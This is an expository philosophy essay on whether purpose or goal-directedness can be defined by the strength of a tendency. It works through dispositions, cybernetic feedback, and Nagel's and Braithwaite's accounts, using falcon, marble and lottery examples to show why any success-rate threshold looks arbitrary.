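# Attributing purpose from dispositions: the problem of how strong a tendency must be

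## Dispositions, tendencies and goals

Behaviour is goal-directed, or purposive, when it happens for the sake of some outcome. A falcon dives in order to catch a pigeon, and a thermostat starts the boiler in order to keep a room warm. Biologists and engineers often describe behaviour this way, but it is hard to say what makes such descriptions true. The outcome lies in the future and may never happen, so it cannot cause the behaviour. Philosophers of science began to study the question seriously in the 1940s, partly because, according to *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024), thermostats, speed governors and heat-seeking missiles suggested that living things were not the only things with goals.

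One popular answer is that a behaviour's purpose depends on what the behaviour tends to bring about. The biologist C. H. Waddington wrote in 1957 that most of an organism's activities "tend to produce a certain characteristic end result". In *Goal Attributions in Biology*, the philosopher of biology Okasha (2022) quotes this remark alongside similar ones by Jacques Monod and Ernst Mayr. Philosophers of the same period tried to turn the idea into a definition, on which behaviour has a goal if it tends, flexibly and reliably, to bring that goal about. But tendencies vary in strength, so such a definition seems to need a threshold at which a tendency is strong enough for behaviour to count as goal-directed, and critics doubt that anyone can say what that threshold is. To judge whether they are right, one needs to know what a tendency is.

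### What a disposition is

A tendency is a kind of disposition, a property that consists in how a thing would behave in certain conditions. The stock example is a fragile glass. In McKitrick's terms (*The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, 1999), the glass's fragility is the disposition, shattering is its manifestation, and striking is the circumstance that triggers the manifestation. Many writers call this circumstance the stimulus.

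According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), nothing about an object's actual behaviour ever seems necessary for it to have the dispositions it has. A wine glass that sits in a cupboard for forty years without a scratch is fragile the whole time. Vetter makes the point about language in *Dispositions without Conditionals*: calling a vase fragile or a person irascible is mainly a comment on what they would or could do, and only secondarily, if at all, on what they are doing.

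A machine that people readily credit with a goal can also have a disposition without showing it. In July, with the heating off at the mains, a thermostat does nothing for weeks, but it still has the disposition to start the boiler when the room cools and current is flowing. If this description left out the current, the thermostat would seem to lose the disposition whenever the power was off, because it would then not start the boiler however cold the room became. Tugby, in *Teleology*, allows something similar for homing missiles, whose goal-directedness may stay inactive until a person launches them.

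A disposition is different from a frequency, which records how often something has happened and depends on which circumstances happened to come up. A wine glass kept in a cupboard is fragile even if it has never broken. A fair coin may land heads on its first seven tosses without being any more disposed to heads than to tails. Frequencies are evidence about dispositions, often the best there is, but they are only as good as the range of circumstances behind them.

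A disposition also differs from a correlation, which is a pattern of two things varying together. Suppose someone comes home at six every evening and turns on a lamp and a radio. The light and the sound are perfectly correlated, but the lamp has no disposition to make the radio play. A disposition can also exist with little correlation. A very good thermostat keeps the indoor temperature almost constant, leaving little variation to correlate with the weather or the boiler's output. Someone who looked only for correlations with room temperature could therefore miss the device that controls it.

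### The simple conditional analysis

If a disposition concerns what a thing would do, the obvious way to define it is with a sentence about what the thing would do. The simple conditional analysis does just this:

*x is disposed to M when S'ed if and only if x would M if it were S'ed.*

Here x is any object, S a stimulus and M a manifestation. Under this analysis, the glass is disposed to break when struck if and only if it would break if struck. *Finkish Dispositions* (Lewis 1997) states the analysis with times added and gives a second example, an irascible man who would become angry if provoked. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. O. Quine endorsed the analysis in some form. It has counterexamples, but most later proposals start from it.

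The word "would" matters in the formula. Rudolf Carnap, who wanted a scientific language built from observation and elementary logic, tried to manage without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that if a thing is put into water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This determines whether a sugar lump in a cup of tea is soluble, but not whether a lump still in the bowl is, because nobody has put that lump into water. The simple conditional analysis covers both lumps, since the dry one would also dissolve if it were put into water. A sentence about what would happen under some condition, whether or not that condition ever comes about, is called a counterfactual conditional.

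Ordinary words often leave the S and the M unstated. For example, a fragile thing can be broken by striking, twisting or shaking it, and a fragile house of cards collapses rather than shatters. Philosophers can avoid this problem by using descriptions that name both parts, such as "the disposition to break in response to being struck". Talk of goals has the same gap. "The falcon is disposed to catch pigeons" leaves out how hungry the falcon is, how far away the pigeon is, and how the wind is blowing.

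### Tendencies

The simple analysis also has trouble with dispositions that manifest only some of the time. If a glass breaks in four drops out of five, "it would break if you dropped it" is a little too strong and "it would not break" is wrong, yet people would readily call the glass fragile.

In 2008, David Manley and Ryan Wasserman offered an analysis that allows for such cases. On their view, x is disposed to M in condition C if and only if x would M in a suitable proportion of C-cases. A C-case is a scenario specific enough to settle everything that causally affects the result, such as the height of the glass's fall, the angle and the hardness of the floor. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that the scenarios must be as specific as possible, more so than Manley and Wasserman imply. In each scenario the glass either would break or would not, so "sometimes"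 refers only to the share of scenarios in which it would break.

The proposal also accounts for comparisons, which the simple analysis cannot. One glass is more disposed to break than another if it would break in a larger share of the cases. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the proposal requires specifying which cases count and how much weight each one gets, and there are infinitely many cases.

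A tendency is a disposition that produces its outcome in some, but not necessarily all, of the relevant conditions, and its strength is the share of those conditions in which it does. Manley and Wasserman think that how large a share is "suitable" depends partly on the condition C and partly on the speaker's context. It also seems to depend on the word. Vetter points out that dictionaries define some dispositional adjectives by what can easily happen and others by what can happen at all. Fragile things are easily broken, whereas a transmissible disease only has to be able to pass from one person to another. A disease that spread in one contact out of a thousand would therefore still be transmissible, while a cup that broke that rarely when dropped would not be fragile.

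### Goals, functions and intentions

The goal of a system is different from the function of a part, though the two are easily confused. A function is what a part or trait is for. A thermostat contains a bimetallic strip, two joined metals that bend as they warm, and in Tugby's description the strip's function is to gauge temperature. The goal of the thermostat as a whole is to keep the room at a certain temperature. Many things have functions but no goals. Coat pegs and fridge magnets are useful, but they are too simple to pursue anything. In Okasha's biological example, it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity or a process.

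Goal and function can differ even when the same behaviour has both. The philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the day. He argued from experiments with artificial lights that the goal of the movement is to keep the surrounding light roughly constant, while its function is to keep the oxygen supply constant. Okasha thinks Wright had the biology slightly wrong and that the benefit is more likely escape from predators, but he accepts the main point. The plankton respond to light, but natural selection may have favoured the movement because of something that merely goes along with light.

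Functions raise a separate difficulty, which is how to distinguish them from mere effects. In the standard example, which Garson gives in *Function and Teleology*, the heart pumps blood and also makes throbbing sounds, but only pumping is its function. Some philosophers explain the difference by history (hearts are there because past hearts pumped), others by what pumping contributes to the organism now. Either way, a heart too diseased to pump can still have pumping as its function, because it belongs to a type of organ that pumps or that natural selection favoured for pumping. Failure is a less immediate worry for functions than for goals because an individual heart can get its function from other hearts, whereas a tendency account has to find a behaviour's goal in the system's own dispositions.

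Goals and functions may still be connected. Ernest Nagel and Christopher Boorse both held that a part has a function by contributing to a goal of the system that contains it. If they were right, any uncertainty about whether a system has goals also makes it uncertain whether its parts have functions.

Purpose in this sense does not require a conscious intention either. The physiologist Charles Sherrington wrote in 1906 that every reflex must be purposive in the light of Darwin's theory. In a passage Garson quotes, he denied that this was evidence of any mental process behind the reflex. Nagel argued more generally that an account of goals in terms of intentions cannot make sense of goals in organisms that have no intentions, in subsystems such as the one that regulates the water content of human blood, or in machines.

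Tugby cites a case against the view that machines borrow their goals from the people who design them. The case comes from Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics. A weapon could turn out to be organised so as to kill innocent people, contrary to what its designer intended. The weapon's goal would then differ from the designer's.

Writers use "purposive" and "goal-directed" in different ways. Mayr reserved "purposive" for an animal's deliberate attempts to reach a goal that it represents to itself, and used "goal-directed" for the wider class of behaviour. Scientists who study animal minds often restrict even "goal-directed" to behaviour that stems from a mental representation of the goal. The threshold problem concerns the wide sense, in which the two terms are interchangeable.

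### Vague, graded and arbitrary

Some complain that nobody can say how strong a tendency must be to justify attributing a purpose. This complaint can mean several things, and a comparison with height helps to separate them.

Height is a graded property, meaning that it comes in amounts. The word "tall" is vague because it has borderline cases. A man of 1.8 metres is neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall, and, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* explains, measuring him further would not settle the question. But gradedness alone does not make a word vague. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science contrasts "tall" with "taller than 173 cm", which also concerns height but has a definite meaning. Nor does vagueness require a measurable quantity. If someone cuts off one head of a two-headed man, it is unclear whether the man has been decapitated.

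A line is arbitrary when there is no reason to put it in one place rather than another. A precise line can still be arbitrary, as when a club admits only people taller than 173 cm but has no reason to prefer 173 to 172 or 174. But a sharp line across a graded quantity can also be well justified. Temperature varies by degrees, for example, but the freezing point of water at ordinary pressure is not arbitrary.

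A threshold can be partly a matter of choice, yet some choices are better than others. Many legal systems treat people as adults from their eighteenth birthday. People change little overnight, and a line at seventeen and a half might have served equally well, but a line at three would not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that when people decide to make a vague word more precise, others can still assess the decision by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much established usage it preserves. Practical stakes can also matter. A program that sorts images into two classes needs a cut-off probability, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the choice depends partly on what the sorting is for.

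Theories of function already involve some imprecision of this sort. For Boorse, a contribution counts as a normal function of an organ when it is typical of that organ in the species, but he concedes that he cannot say exactly how often the organ has to make it. Tugby, who reports the concession, adds that rival theories face a similar question and that concepts in philosophy and science are not guaranteed to be perfectly precise. This is a fair reply to the objection that the threshold is vague, but it does not address the objections that the threshold is arbitrary or applies to the wrong quantity.

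### A falcon and a marble

Two cases familiar from the literature illustrate the problem. The figures are hypothetical.

A falcon hunting pigeons over open ground follows a pigeon when it swerves and flies around trees in the way. It can attack from many starting points, which philosophers call plasticity, and correct for many disturbances, which they call persistence. Even so, only 1 in 10 of its attacks ends in a kill.

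A marble lies at the bottom of a smooth bowl. Someone pushes it up the side many times, in different directions. After 99 pushes out of 100, it rolls back, rocks to and fro, and comes to rest where it started. The remaining push is hard enough to send it over the rim.

Suppose both figures hold over a fair range of hunts and pushes, so that they measure real tendencies rather than luck. The marble then reaches the bottom of its bowl nearly ten times as reliably as the falcon catches its prey. Which of them is purposive?

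## Defining purpose by what behaviour tends to bring about

Most people would pick the falcon, and a definition of goal-directed behaviour ought to explain why. The philosophers and scientists who first tried to write such a definition also wanted it to cover things such as a kidney, which helps to keep the water content of blood steady, and a heat-seeking missile, which turns when its target turns. Tugby argues that if we can legitimately say all three have goals, they should have something in common that justifies saying so.

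The most developed answer is the system-property account, a name that comes from Nagel. On this account, goal-directedness is a pattern of flexible behaviour that results from how a system is organised, and one can define the pattern without words like "goal" or "purpose". Many writers call the account cybernetic, after cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

### What the definition had to do without

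Philosophers call explanations by purpose teleological. The word goes back to a Latin treatise Christian Wolff published in 1728, according to *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990). By the 1940s such explanations had a poor reputation in science. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, thought this was mainly because people took them to involve a cause that comes later than its effect. If a falcon dives now and catches a pigeon two seconds later, and the catch explains the dive, then a later event seems to cause an earlier one. Explaining the dive by a tendency avoids this difficulty, because the falcon already has the tendency when it starts to dive.

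The definition also had to avoid appealing to minds or designers. Explaining a missile's goal by its designer's intention would explain one kind of purpose by another, when the aim was to define purpose in other terms. The account does not rely on natural selection either. Evolution may explain how falcons came to be organised as they are, just as engineering explains missiles, but Tugby notes that on the system-property account, a system that came together by accident could still have a goal if it were organised in the right way.

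In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau rejects the account but grants that, if it worked, it would unify a wide range of phenomena without relying on anthropomorphism or future causes. It would also use only descriptive and quantitative terms.

Biologists had already described this pattern. In 1945 the Scottish marine biologist E. S. Russell wrote a book whose chapter on the marks of goal-directed activity was reprinted in 2018 as *Goal-Directed Activity in Life*. In the book he emphasised persistence in the face of difficulties and "the use of alternative means towards the same end". Such behaviour is easy to recognise in a hunting falcon, but "means" and "end" are themselves words for purpose, so a definition would have to replace them.

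### Steering by error

Rosenblueth, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow started from machines that steer. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces their paper to Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device meant to calculate from tracking data where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell could reach it.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a final condition, in which the behaving object stands in a definite relation in space or time to another object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism qualifies because its movements lead towards contact with a ship. A clock is designed for a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not qualify because its hands are not moving towards any final condition. A gun does not qualify either, since a person can just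 as well fire it at random.

Rosenblueth and colleagues admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague. They kept the concept of purpose anyway, partly because people select outcomes when they act. When someone decides to drink from a glass, for example, the muscles contract as needed without a separate decision about each one. To gain precision, they reserved the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour controlled by negative feedback, in which the gap between the object and its goal controls what the object does next so as to reduce the gap.

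A simple model shows how this works. Suppose a torpedo's heading is off by some angle, and at each step the steering turns it by a fixed multiple *k* of the error. If *e* is the error before a step, the error after it is

*(1 − k) × e*.

With *k* at 0.5, an error of 10 degrees shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25. With *k* at 1.5, the torpedo overshoots by less each time, going from 10 degrees left to 5 right to 2.5 left. With *k* at 2.5, it overshoots by more each time, so the error grows from 10 degrees left to 15 right to 22.5 left, and the torpedo misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues described this kind of failure and compared it to a symptom of disease in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. A patient who tries to drink swings the glass more and more widely as it nears the mouth, until the water spills.

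Some purposeful behaviour involves no correction once it has begun. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too quickly for its eyes to guide the movement. Rosenblueth and colleagues counted the strike as purposeful but not as teleological in their narrower sense. They also distinguished behaviour that follows a target from behaviour that predicts where it will be. An amoeba moves towards the current location of a stimulus's source, whereas a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse will be.

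The idea of negative feedback specifies a kind of process but not how effective it has to be. In the simple model, any value of *k* between 0 and 2 eventually brings the error as close to zero as one likes. But with *k* at 0.01, the torpedo needs 69 steps to halve its error, and by then a moving ship may be out of reach. This torpedo still steers by its error, just as a more effective one does. If it corrects its error too weakly to have the goal of hitting ships, the definition needs a minimum effectiveness, which Rosenblueth and colleagues did not give.

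### Responses that match their circumstances

In *Analytical Biology* (1950), Gerd Sommerhoff tried to describe the same pattern without tying it to feedback. His central concept was directive correlation, a relation between a response, the circumstances it has to suit, and an outcome that depends on both.

Suppose a pigeon can swerve left or right, the falcon can turn left or right, and the falcon catches the pigeon only if both go the same way. The start of the pigeon's swerve determines where the pigeon will be a moment later and, through the falcon's eyes and muscles, where the falcon will be. The two positions match because both depend on the same earlier event. If the pigeon had swerved the other way, the falcon would have turned the other way too, and the birds would still have met. The falcon's turn is therefore directively correlated with the pigeon's position, with respect to the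 catch.

Directive correlation is more than a correlation because it concerns what the response would have been in different circumstances. Even a single successful turn can therefore be an instance of it, as long as the falcon would have turned differently for a different swerve. It also requires that the matching combinations of swerve and turn produce the outcome and the others do not.

The definition requires that the response would still have been right in a set of other circumstances, but it does not specify how large that set must be. A falcon that could match only two swerves would satisfy the definition, as would one that could match two hundred.

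### Plasticity and persistence

The philosopher of science R. B. Braithwaite approached the problem by asking under how many conditions a system reaches the same outcome. In *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*, Kodaj credits him with a concept of plasticity in a 1947 paper. Braithwaite developed the concept in *Scientific Explanation* (1953).

A system in a given internal state could meet various external conditions, each leading to a chain of events. Some of these chains end in the outcome G. Braithwaite called the set of conditions that lead to G the variancy. For a falcon in a certain state of hunger and health, with a catch as G, the variancy might include still air with the pigeon to the north, or a light headwind with the pigeon to the east. Behaviour is plastic with respect to G when the variancy has more than one member. Plasticity is therefore a property of the falcon and not of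 any one flight, since a single flight follows only one path.

Braithwaite used the variancy to explain why talk of goals is useful. An observer who has watched a falcon in many conditions can learn roughly which ones lead to a catch. If today's conditions are among them, the observer can predict a catch without knowing which path the falcon will take or how its nerves and muscles work. The prediction relies on past observation and ordinary causes, so it doesn't require the catch to influence the flight that came before it.

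System-property theorists usually pair plasticity with persistence. Tugby defines both without words for purpose:

- **Plasticity:** a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it achieves that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
- **Persistence:** a system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if, when disturbances within a certain range occur, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a causal path to the outcome.

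In this definition, a disturbance is anything that would prevent the outcome if the system did not compensate for it. If the outcome is a falcon catching a pigeon, a gust that would carry the falcon past the pigeon is a disturbance, but one that only ruffles the falcon's feathers is not.

One of these properties can be present without the other. A set of railway points might send a train to the same station by any of five lines, which makes the train's arrival plastic. But if a tree falls across the chosen line after the train has left the points, the train stops, so its arrival is not persistent. Theorists in this tradition treat the combination of plasticity and persistence as the mark of a goal.

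Both definitions leave an amount unspecified. "Different starting positions" could mean two or two thousand, and the "certain range" of disturbances could be wide or narrow. Requiring more than one member in the variancy sets a definite minimum, but a very low one. Even a boulder would meet it if it could reach the same valley floor by either of two gullies.

### Nagel's definition

Ernest Nagel gave the account its most exact form in *The Structure of Science* (1961) and defended a revised version in lectures published in 1979. Tugby sets out Nagel's definition of a "directively organized" system, which applies to human body temperature as follows.

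1. Choose a system S, its environment E, and a state G that S has or is able to have. Let S be an adult's body and G a core temperature between 36.8°C and 37.2°C.
2. Identify the parts or processes of S that causally affect whether it is in G. Let A be the loss of heat through the skin and B the production of heat in the muscles and organs.
3. Describe each of them with a state variable, and the condition of S at a given time by all the values together. At rest in a warm room, suppose A and B are both 100 watts, which can be written (100, 100). The body gains as much heat as it loses, so its temperature stays at 37°C.
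4. Find a primary variation, meaning a change in one of the variables that would take S out of G if the others stayed as they were. Someone opens a window, and heat loss rises by 20 watts, to give (120, 100).
5. Check whether the other variables then change so that S remains in G or returns to it. The body starts to shiver, and heat production also rises by 20 watts, to give (120, 120).

These illustrative figures show why the change at step 4 threatens G. A shortfall of 20 watts amounts to 72,000 joules an hour. Losing that much heat cools a 70-kilogram body by about 0.3°C, so without compensation its temperature would drop below 36.8°C in about forty minutes. If shivering makes up the shortfall after ten minutes, the temperature falls by only about 0.05°C and the body stays in G.

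If S responds to primary variations in this way, it is directively organised towards G. The definition can also cover changes in the environment by adding a variable, such as room temperature. Nagel also required G to be distinctive of the system, not just a state it happens to be in.

The system that regulates water in the blood follows the same pattern, with two means of correction. In Bedau's description, the kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, and together they keep the concentration at about 90%. When the concentration starts to rise after a long drink, or to fall after heavy sweating, the kidneys and muscles both change their rates to bring it back.

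Nagel added that the state variables must be independent. Within certain limits, any value of one must be compatible with any value of the others at the same moment. In the temperature example, a body can lose 120 watts while producing 100, or produce 120 while losing 100. The two rates match because of how the body connects its temperature sensors to its muscles, not because a law of nature makes them equal. Nagel's own illustration was the Watt governor, a pair of weighted arms that spin with a steam engine and spread outwards as it speeds up, which reduces the flow of steam. When the governor is not connected to the engine, the arms can have any spread at any engine speed. Nagel used this requirement to exclude pendulums and marbles in bowls from the class of goal-directed systems.

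The definition does not specify a mechanism, which its defenders see as a strength. An investigator can open windows, measure temperatures and find out what a body maintains before knowing anything about the nerves involved. This matters especially for those who, like Nagel, explain a part's function by its contribution to a goal. Their explanation would be circular if identifying the goal required knowing the functions of the parts.

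Nagel held that "the body shivers in order to stay warm" means that shivering is one of the changes by which the body keeps its temperature within a certain range. A physiologist could describe the same events by starting from the cold air and following the causes forward. Nagel thought the two descriptions differ only in whether they emphasise the end of the process or the conditions that start it.

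### How much compensation is enough?

Nagel's account is exact enough to show which quantities he left open. Suppose shivering can add at most 300 watts, so the body in the example can stay in G at any heat loss from 100 to 400 watts. Suppose also that a second body can add only 30 watts, and a third only 1. All three compensate for some primary variations but not for others. Nagel did not specify how many changes a system must be able to handle, and Tugby remarks that any specific number would seem somewhat arbitrary. Nagel said instead that systems can be directively organised to a greater or lesser degree.

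The width of G is also unsettled. If G were a temperature of exactly 37°C, no living body would stay in it for long. If G ran from 20°C to 50°C, the open window would not take the body out of G for more than two days, so it would hardly count as a primary variation. Widening G makes it easier to maintain but leaves the body less to compensate for. Bedau notes that the systems approach does not require perfect success, since a system may oscillate around its goal state or approach it gradually. Someone then has to decide how large the oscillations may be and how long the approach may take.

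Measurement can replace some of these loose terms with numbers. Wallenmaier (1973), in *An Explication of the Physiological Concept of Function*, began with an informal notion of self-regulation, in which active compensation keeps a process's output "relatively steady". He then defined an amount of self-regulation using tools similar to those of information theory. His measure compares how much of the variety in the disturbances passes through the controller to the regulated quantity with how much would reach that quantity without the controller. This kind of measure can rank the three bodies in the example, but it does not settle how much self-regulation a body needs to have a goal.

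### Behaviour that occurs because of its tendency

Charles Taylor, in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), and Larry Wright, in *Teleological Explanations* (1976), made the cause of the behaviour part of the definition. Koons, in *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation*, gives their formula in two clauses. B occurs for the sake of G if and only if:

1. B tends to bring about G; and
2. B occurs because it tends to bring about G.

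Running for a bus on a cold morning produces a lot of heat, so it tends to keep the runner warm and satisfies the first clause with warmth as G. But the runner would have run just as fast on a warm day. The running occurs because it tends to get the runner to the stop in time, so catching the bus is its purpose and warmth is a side effect. Shivering also tends to keep a person warm, and if it occurs because of that tendency, it occurs for the sake of warmth.

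Koons calls this higher-order causation, because the causal connection between B and G is itself among the causes of B. As with the system-property account, nothing has to act backwards in time. The fact that shivering tends to warm a body explains the shivering, and this fact holds before any particular bout has warmed anyone. Unlike the system-property account, the formula does not require plasticity or persistence, so an unvarying reflex could satisfy it, provided the reflex occurred because of what it tends to do.

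Both clauses use the word "tends" without specifying how strong the tendency must be. The falcon's attacks end in a kill 1 time in 10. In Koons's own theory of causation, a cause makes its effect either necessary or highly probable. If "tends to bring about" is understood in that way, the falcon does not attack for the sake of a kill. On a weaker reading, an attack only has to make a kill more likely than it would otherwise have been. The falcon easily passes this test, but so does someone who buys one ticket in a lottery of ten million. We naturally say that people buy lottery tickets in order to win, which counts in favour of the weaker reading. But if one chance in ten million is enough, the first clause seems to rule out only behaviour that has no chance of success.

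## Why any threshold for the tendency looks arbitrary

None of these definitions includes a minimum strength. A defender could simply choose one, such as success in half of all attempts, but critics doubt that any choice would work. Their objections fit together into one argument:

1. If behaviour has a purpose because it tends to bring about an outcome, there must be a threshold, a least strength of tendency at which it has one.
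2. With a low threshold, some behaviour that has no purpose qualifies.
3. With a high threshold, some behaviour that has a purpose does not qualify.
4. No threshold in between avoids both mistakes.
5. Nothing about the behaviour settles how to measure the strength of its tendency, or in which circumstances.
6. So any threshold is either wrong or arbitrary.

A threshold is hard to avoid if behaviour either has a purpose or lacks one. Treating the most frequent outcome as the goal requires no number, but it implies that the falcon's attacks are aimed at missing, since most of them miss. Counting every tendency, however weak, only sets the threshold just above zero. It also implies that running for a bus is aimed at twisting an ankle, because running makes that slightly more likely, though nobody runs for that reason. The remaining option is to treat purpose as a matter of degree and accept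 that even the marble has a little of it, as some defenders of the system-property account do.

### Marbles and pendulums

The marble is the standard example of something that qualifies as goal-directed too easily. Bedau finds both marks of a goal in its behaviour, which is plastic because the marble can reach the bottom of the bowl from any side, and persistent because the marble rolls back when something deflects it. Richard Taylor (not Charles Taylor) raised the same problem in 1950 with a pendulum, which returns to its lowest point in smaller and smaller swings after a gust of wind disturbs it. Similarly, a cup of tea cools to room temperature however hot it starts, and does so again if someone reheats it.

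All three reach the same end almost without fail, so they would pass even a strict threshold. In a passage Bedau quotes, Nagel admitted that if such cases counted as goal-directed, so would "well nigh all processes", and the concept would be superfluous.

Nagel's reply was the requirement that the state variables be independent. In a bowl with a spherical curve, the force that pulls the marble back along the surface is

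*W × d / R*,

where *W* is the marble's weight, *d* its horizontal distance from the centre and *R* the radius of the curve. If *R* is 10 cm and the marble is 2 cm from the centre, the force is a fifth of the marble's weight and cannot be anything else. The shivering body's heat loss and heat production can come apart, whereas the marble's position and the force on it cannot.

This seems to capture a real difference, but Nagel did not make clear which variables have to be independent. Bedau tries several readings and finds a counterexample to each.

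The condition may require only that at least two of the variables governing the system be independent of each other. Bedau imagines a pendulum hanging from a rubber band whose length changes with the local temperature. Temperature and gravity are independent, so this pendulum would meet the condition, but a stretchy string does not give a pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums would meet it too, because they are affected by things like air resistance that do not depend on gravity. On this reading, the condition excludes only idealised pendulums.

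Requiring two independent forces that restore the system would not rule out systems that have no goal. The kidneys and the muscles meet this requirement, because both restore the concentration of water in the blood. But a pendulum, which has no goal, also meets it if the bob is steel and there is a magnet underneath, because gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back to its lowest point. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, because each responds to the water in the blood and not to the other.

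A different reading is that whatever restores the system must be independent of whatever disturbs it. This excludes all the pendulums, but also the shivering body. A body keeps its temperature steady by matching its heat production to its heat loss, so the two are not independent while it is working properly.

Nagel revised the condition in response to this last problem, which the philosopher Andrew Woodfield had raised. The revised condition allows the restoring and disturbing variables to match, as long as the match depends on how the system is put together and not on the laws of nature alone. If someone disconnects a Watt governor from its engine, the engine's speed and the spread of the arms no longer match. Bedau answers that the same is true of the marble, because nothing pushes it back if someone shatters the bowl.

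If *R* is 20 cm instead of 10, the force on a marble 2 cm from the centre falls from a fifth of its weight to a tenth. The match between position and force therefore depends on the shape of the bowl, just as the match between speed and spread depends on the linkage, so the revised condition does not separate the marble from the governor. A defender of Nagel could object that a disconnected governor still has arms, which can take any position, whereas a shattered bowl leaves no restoring force to vary. But changing the bowl's shape is enough to change the match, and it leaves a restoring force in place.

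Requiring a complicated connection between disturbance and correction does not help either. Bedau describes a pendulum with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose temperature depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. This pendulum is much more complicated than a thermostat, but it has no more of a goal than a plain pendulum does.

Tugby considers another way to exclude the marble: requiring negative feedback. A thermostat has one part that detects the temperature and another that acts on the result, while a marble has no such parts. This requirement gives the answer most people expect about marbles and pendulums. It also excludes a snake's strike at a frog, which Rosenblueth and colleagues counted as purposeful even though no feedback guides the strike.

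Even if one of these conditions worked, it would not justify the threshold. Each excludes the marble because of how the marble works, however strong its tendency to return to the bottom. Bedau's own suggestion, that the marble's behaviour lacks a goal because it does no good to anything, does not depend on the strength of the tendency either.

The objection depends on the judgement that the marble has no goal. Tugby warns that firm conclusions are hard to draw from such counterexamples, because they rely on intuitions about what falls under a concept. However, someone who gives up the intuition that marbles have no goal also has to give up the same intuition about cups of tea and most other things that settle into a steady state.

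### Falcons, lottery tickets and cuttlefish

A high threshold has the opposite problem. At 0.5, the falcon's attacks have no purpose, because only 1 in 10 ends in a kill.

Tugby cites two more extreme cases, a lottery example from the philosopher Douglas Ehring and a cuttlefish example from Woodfield, as challenges to the idea that goal-directed behaviour must be plastic and persistent. The lottery could challenge this idea because someone who has bought a ticket can do nothing more to bring about a win, and can't compensate if the wrong numbers come up. Yet people buy tickets in order to win, however long the odds. Someone who bought five million of the ten million tickets in a lottery would have a 50% chance of winning, but it would be odd to say that this purchase had a purpose and the purchase of a single ticket did not.

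Behaviour without intentions can also have a very low success rate. This matters because a defender might exclude the lottery on the grounds that people have intentions and the account is meant for things that may not. A sperm cell swims towards an egg by following chemical signals. Tens of millions may set out, and usually no more than one fertilises the egg, so each cell's chance of success is close to that of the lottery ticket. If the falcon's attack is directed at a kill, it is hard to see why the sperm cell's swimming should not be directed at an egg.

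Whether a behaviour passes a threshold can also depend on how much of the behaviour one counts. A cuttlefish catches a prawn by shooting out two tentacles, so quickly that it cannot correct their aim on the way. The strike may hit the prawn most of the time, and so pass a threshold for success, but it would fail a threshold for persistence because it does not compensate for anything once it has begun. One can reply that the cuttlefish turned to face the prawn and moved into range beforehand, and that it could have corrected those movements. The hunt as a whole is then persistent, though its last and most important part is not.

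### Thresholds in between

If the marble's success rate were low and the falcon's were high, a threshold between them would give the right answer about both. But their rates are the other way round, so a threshold between them gets both cases wrong:

| Threshold | Falcon (0.10) | Marble (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | qualifies | qualifies |
| 0.50 | does not qualify | qualifies |
| 0.995 | does not qualify | does not qualify |

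Every threshold misclassifies at least one of the two cases, and any threshold above 0.10 and up to 0.99 misclassifies both. This happens because the case without purpose has the higher success rate, which moving the threshold cannot change.

A defender might count course corrections instead of kills. Tugby's definition of persistence requires a system to stay on a causal path to the outcome, and a falcon may do that for most of a chase even if the pigeon escapes. Suppose the falcon corrects its course properly after 9 out of 10 swerves by the pigeon. Its score rises from 0.10 to 0.90, which seems a fairer measure of how well it hunts. But the marble heads back towards the bottom after 99 out of 100 pushes, so its score is still higher, at 0.99.

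### What "strength" measures

So far, the strength of a tendency has meant its success rate. But a success rate doesn't account for the baseline, which is how often the outcome would occur without the behaviour, or if the behaviour were random. If it rains on nine days out of ten, a rain dance has a success rate of 0.9 even if dancing doesn't affect the weather.

Different ways of taking the baseline into account can disagree. Suppose a tern catches a fish in 2% of its dives and would catch one in 0.1% if it dived at random. Suppose also that a jay has a 90% chance of surviving the winter if it stores acorns and a 60% chance if it doesn't.

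| | With the behaviour | Baseline | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tern catching a fish | 0.02 | 0.001 | 20 | 0.019 |
| Jay surviving the winter | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.5 | 0.30 |

The tern's aim makes a catch 20 times as likely but raises the chance of one by less than two percentage points. The jay's acorns make survival only 1.5 times as likely but raise the chance of it by thirty points. Requiring behaviour to double the chance of its outcome would exclude the jay, while requiring it to add at least ten percentage points would exclude the tern. Both measures are reasonable, and both birds seem to be doing something for a purpose.

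The lottery ticket shows how much the measures can disagree. Buying one ticket raises the chance of winning from zero to one in ten million. The difference is 0.0000001, which is lower than any threshold anyone would be likely to propose, so by this measure the purchase has almost no tendency to produce a win. But the ratio has no upper limit, because it involves dividing by zero, so by that measure the tendency is as strong as possible.

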